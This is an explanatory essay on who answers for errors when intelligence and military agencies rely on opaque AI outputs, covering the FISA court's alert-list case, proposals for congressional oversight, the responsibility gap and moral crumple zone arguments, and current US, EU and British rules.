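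Whistleblowers can reveal what people in an agency know, such as a failed test that a manager ignored. The public knows about SKYNET and the Chinese ship report because insiders talked to journalists or gave them documents. But insiders can only report problems they have noticed. If a classifier makes more mistakes about one ethnic group and nobody has counted the mistakes, insiders won't know there is a problem to report.

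#### The surveillance court

Judges rarely review intelligence decisions, and they tend to defer to the government when they do. The main exception is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret to approve some kinds of surveillance. Deeks recalls a non-AI case in which ODNI misunderstood how the NSA's surveillance tools worked and misrepresented them to this court.

Declassified rulings from 2009 describe a misunderstanding about an NSA surveillance program. The court had allowed the NSA to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, on condition that it searched them only for numbers reasonably suspected of links to terrorism. Software compared each day's records with an "alert list", and the government told the court that every number on the list met this standard. In January 2009 it admitted that only 1,935 of 17,835 did. The NSA explained that no single person had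 a complete technical understanding of the system. Judge Reggie Walton found that the court had relied on a flawed description for more than two years. For several months, he made the NSA seek approval for almost every search.

The alert list was an ordinary program that compared numbers. Its engineers could have explained it, but nobody had checked what the lawyers were telling the judge against what the engineers knew. If the system had been a neural network, the lawyers could have described its design accurately and the judge still would not have known what it tended to flag.

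The same court has shown that a judge can control a system without tracing its steps. In 2011 it learned that the NSA's collection from internet cables was picking up messages sent entirely within the United States. NSA staff read a random sample of 50,440 items out of about 13 million, and Judge John Bates used the results to estimate that the agency was collecting tens of thousands of such messages a year. He ruled part of the programme unlawful. A court could require the same kind of count for an AI tool if people can establish the right answer for each sampled item.

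### Deeks's remedies and the objections to them

Deeks wants Congress to pass a law on high-risk AI modelled on the one for covert action, which requires the president to approve each operation in writing and inform the intelligence committees. If Congress cannot agree on such a law, she wants it to at least require regular reports. She also proposes a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff, and a review process within the executive branch. Allies and technology companies could also apply some pressure, because the government needs their cooperation.

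Faiza Patel, who works on national security at the Brennan Center, a legal institute, supports more reporting but doubts that the covert action model fits. A covert operation is a distinct event that a president can approve, whereas an AI system on a battlefield may run all the time and produce thousands of outputs a day. Congress cannot usefully hear about each one, so it would have to decide which events matter.

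This objection is serious, but Congress could address it by requiring notice whenever an AI output was the main ground for a proposed use of force, or whenever an agency withdrew a report because of an AI error. The Chinese ship case would have met both conditions. Such a rule would work only if agencies recorded which claims came from AI.

Patel also questions whether the surveillance court would ask for a system's training data and error rates, as Deeks expects, and suggests that Congress should require the government to supply them. She is more sceptical about the companies, which want the government's business and warn that regulation would slow innovation. Even Deeks accepts that they may exaggerate what their products can do. A company that tries to restrict how the government uses its product may lose the contract, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests.

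Patel would rely more on overseers inside the executive branch, and wants Congress to guarantee their staff and budgets because the administration was already making sweeping cuts to oversight staff. Deeks models one proposal on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body with access to classified information. The board lost its quorum in January 2025, when the president removed three of its members. The previous summer, the campaign group EPIC (2024) had asked the board to find out how intelligence agencies assign liability when AI contributes to a decision, and whether anyone can tell afterwards that it did.

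### How responsibility scatters

Suppose an agency buys a program that identifies weapons stores in satellite images. The program flags a warehouse, an analyst includes it in a report, a commander orders a strike, and the building turns out to have held grain. The analyst can say that she used an approved tool as her training required. The commander relied on a finished report from a competent agency. The agency relied on the vendor's tests, and the vendor had warned users in its manual to verify every output. Each defence is reasonable, but together they leave nobody answerable for the strike.

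American law gives the vendor an additional defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. This rule made sense for the helicopter escape hatch in that case, which government engineers could inspect. It is less clear what it means to approve a precise specification for a network whose behaviour comes from training.

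#### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004) that in some cases nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be responsible for what it does. He started from the usual view that a person is responsible for a machine's actions only if she knows enough about its behaviour and has enough control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine meets this condition because she fixes its rules in advance. A learning machine changes its rules through experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

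The usual reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they could not predict the harm. Someone who keeps a tiger in a garden does not know whom it will bite, but the law holds her liable if it bites someone. An official who deploys a network without testing it has likewise made a choice she fully controlled.

The gap is also smaller when a machine only advises. In the case of the Chinese ship, someone chose to ask a chatbot, and someone chose to circulate the answer without checking it against the manifest. People had plenty of control and did not use it. Matthias's argument is strongest when everyone took reasonable care. If the agency had tested the warehouse program on 3,000 similar buildings, and the commander had checked the image, perhaps nobody would deserve blame. The government could still owe compensation, because a duty to repair harm does not require fault.

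#### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, described a nearly opposite danger in "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the system and the institution behind it.

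One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, who had acted on what the panel showed.

Subpostmasters had to sign Horizon's accounts but could not look inside the system, and the Post Office held them responsible for its errors. If the account in +972 Magazine is right, an Israeli officer who had 20 seconds to approve each target that Lavender suggested was in a similar position, because his approval made him look responsible for a judgement he had no time to make.

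Putting a person "in the loop" can make accountability worse if that person's job is impossible. The Cipher Brief recommends defining what a reviewer has to verify and which decisions an agency may never delegate to a tool. Defining the checks helps only if the reviewer has the time and access to carry them out. If a supervisor expects one person to approve 1,000 targets in a day, the supervisor should answer for the errors, not the reviewer, because she set the pace.

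#### Whether command responsibility is enough

Many military lawyers reply that under existing law, a commander who orders an attack is already responsible for it, whatever tools her staff used. The laws of war require those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. A commander who strikes because of an unchecked output, when she had time to check it, has failed in this duty. On this view, AI doesn't change who is responsible, and talk of a responsibility gap may even give commanders an excuse.

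This answer works better for reckless decisions than for careful ones, because courts judge a commander on the information reasonably available to her at the time, and an honest and reasonable mistake is not a crime. The outcome therefore depends on whether it was reasonable to believe an opaque output, and the law has no settled standard for this.

Under the narrower doctrine of command responsibility, a superior answers for crimes by her subordinates that she knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. This doctrine fits even less well because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime. A program cannot commit a crime, and an analyst who believed its output usually has not committed one either.

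Cases that did not involve AI also suggest that existing law seldom punishes mistakes as crimes. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people after its crew mistook the building for a Taliban position. The military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted nobody, because its investigators concluded that the crew had not known they were firing on a hospital.

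An agency need not rely on criminal law alone, because it can decide before using a system who will answer for what. Deeks mentions that Volvo has promised to accept responsibility for accidents caused by its self-driving cars. EPIC proposes that intelligence agencies name a person who is liable for decisions based on AI outputs, and that after a failure they audit both the system and that person's use of it. The audit keeps the policy from creating another crumple zone, because it gives the named person a chance to show that the system was at fault.

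### The rules on opaque inputs

#### The United States

The rules for American intelligence mostly govern how analysts work. An agency can comply with ODNI's Directive 505 and still use a system whose inferences nobody can trace, because the directive's requirements are qualified.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be tested realistically, to be understandable to trained operators, and to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Patel objects that the directive doesn't define "appropriate" or settle who is accountable if a system causes unlawful harm. Because the directive applies to weapons, it would not have covered a chatbot that wrote a report about a ship, even though the report nearly led to the use of force.

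The rule closest to the ship case was in a framework issued with the Biden administration's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI. It prohibited agencies from distributing intelligence reports based solely on AI outputs unless they clearly warned readers. The framework also required testing, training and human oversight for "high-impact" uses, along with annual inventories of those uses.

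The word "solely" would have left a large loophole, because an analyst who added one sentence from a human source could argue that the warning was no longer needed. It is also uncertain how far the framework still applies. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the memorandum and told officials to review everything the government had done under it. Patel still treated the memorandum's reporting requirements as current in July 2025, but the administration's later strategy for military AI emphasises speed and fewer restrictions.

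#### Europe and Britain

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act contains the most specific duty about automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated systems. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of this bias, interpret outputs correctly, and disregard an output or stop the system. For systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

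Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not yet apply, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Even then it will not cover military intelligence, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. If a police force and an intelligence service use the same face-recognition program, the police will have duties under the Act that the intelligence service will not.

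Britain has no equivalent law. The Ministry of Defence adopted five principles for AI in 2022, one of which requires the relevant people to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. In 2024 it turned these into more detailed instructions, JSP 936, which also calls for senior officers responsible for AI ethics. These are internal rules, so an outsider harmed by a mistake generally cannot enforce them in court, and they do not bind intelligence agencies outside the ministry, such as GCHQ and MI6.

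| Rule | Main demand about opaque inputs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| ODNI's Directive 505 | Tools that support sourcing standards, with traceable data | Applies only "when relevant" and as far as practicable |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Tested systems that operators understand | Covers weapons, not intelligence reports |
| US framework of October 2024 | A warning on reports based solely on AI | Present force uncertain |
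| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers who can interpret and override outputs | Excludes military and national security uses, and not yet in application |
| British defence rules | Outputs that the relevant people understand | Internal to the Ministry of Defence |

#### Duties the rules leave out

None of these rules clearly requires analysts to mark which claims in a finished report came from an AI system. ODNI's citation standard of December 2024 covers AI-generated reporting drawn from open and commercial sources, but the ship report mixed such sources with secret intercepts. If AI tools help with nearly every report, a general warning at the top will soon mean nothing to readers. It would be more useful to label each AI-generated claim and state whether anyone had checked it.

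The rules are also weak on keeping evidence. To investigate a failure, an inspector would need the analyst's exact question, the version of the model, the records it retrieved and its full answer. Suppliers update commercial chatbots often, so the same question may get a different answer a month later. Under the American evidence committee's note on Rule 707, judges should consider what records a system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce its output. A company in a contract dispute could therefore be better protected against an opaque output than the crew of a ship that a navy is about to board.

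Agencies also have no general duty to tell Congress or a court when they discover that an AI output misled them. The surveillance court is a partial exception, since its rules require the government to correct false statements it has made to the judges. The government disclosed the problem with the alert list under that requirement in 2009, after using the list for nearly three years.
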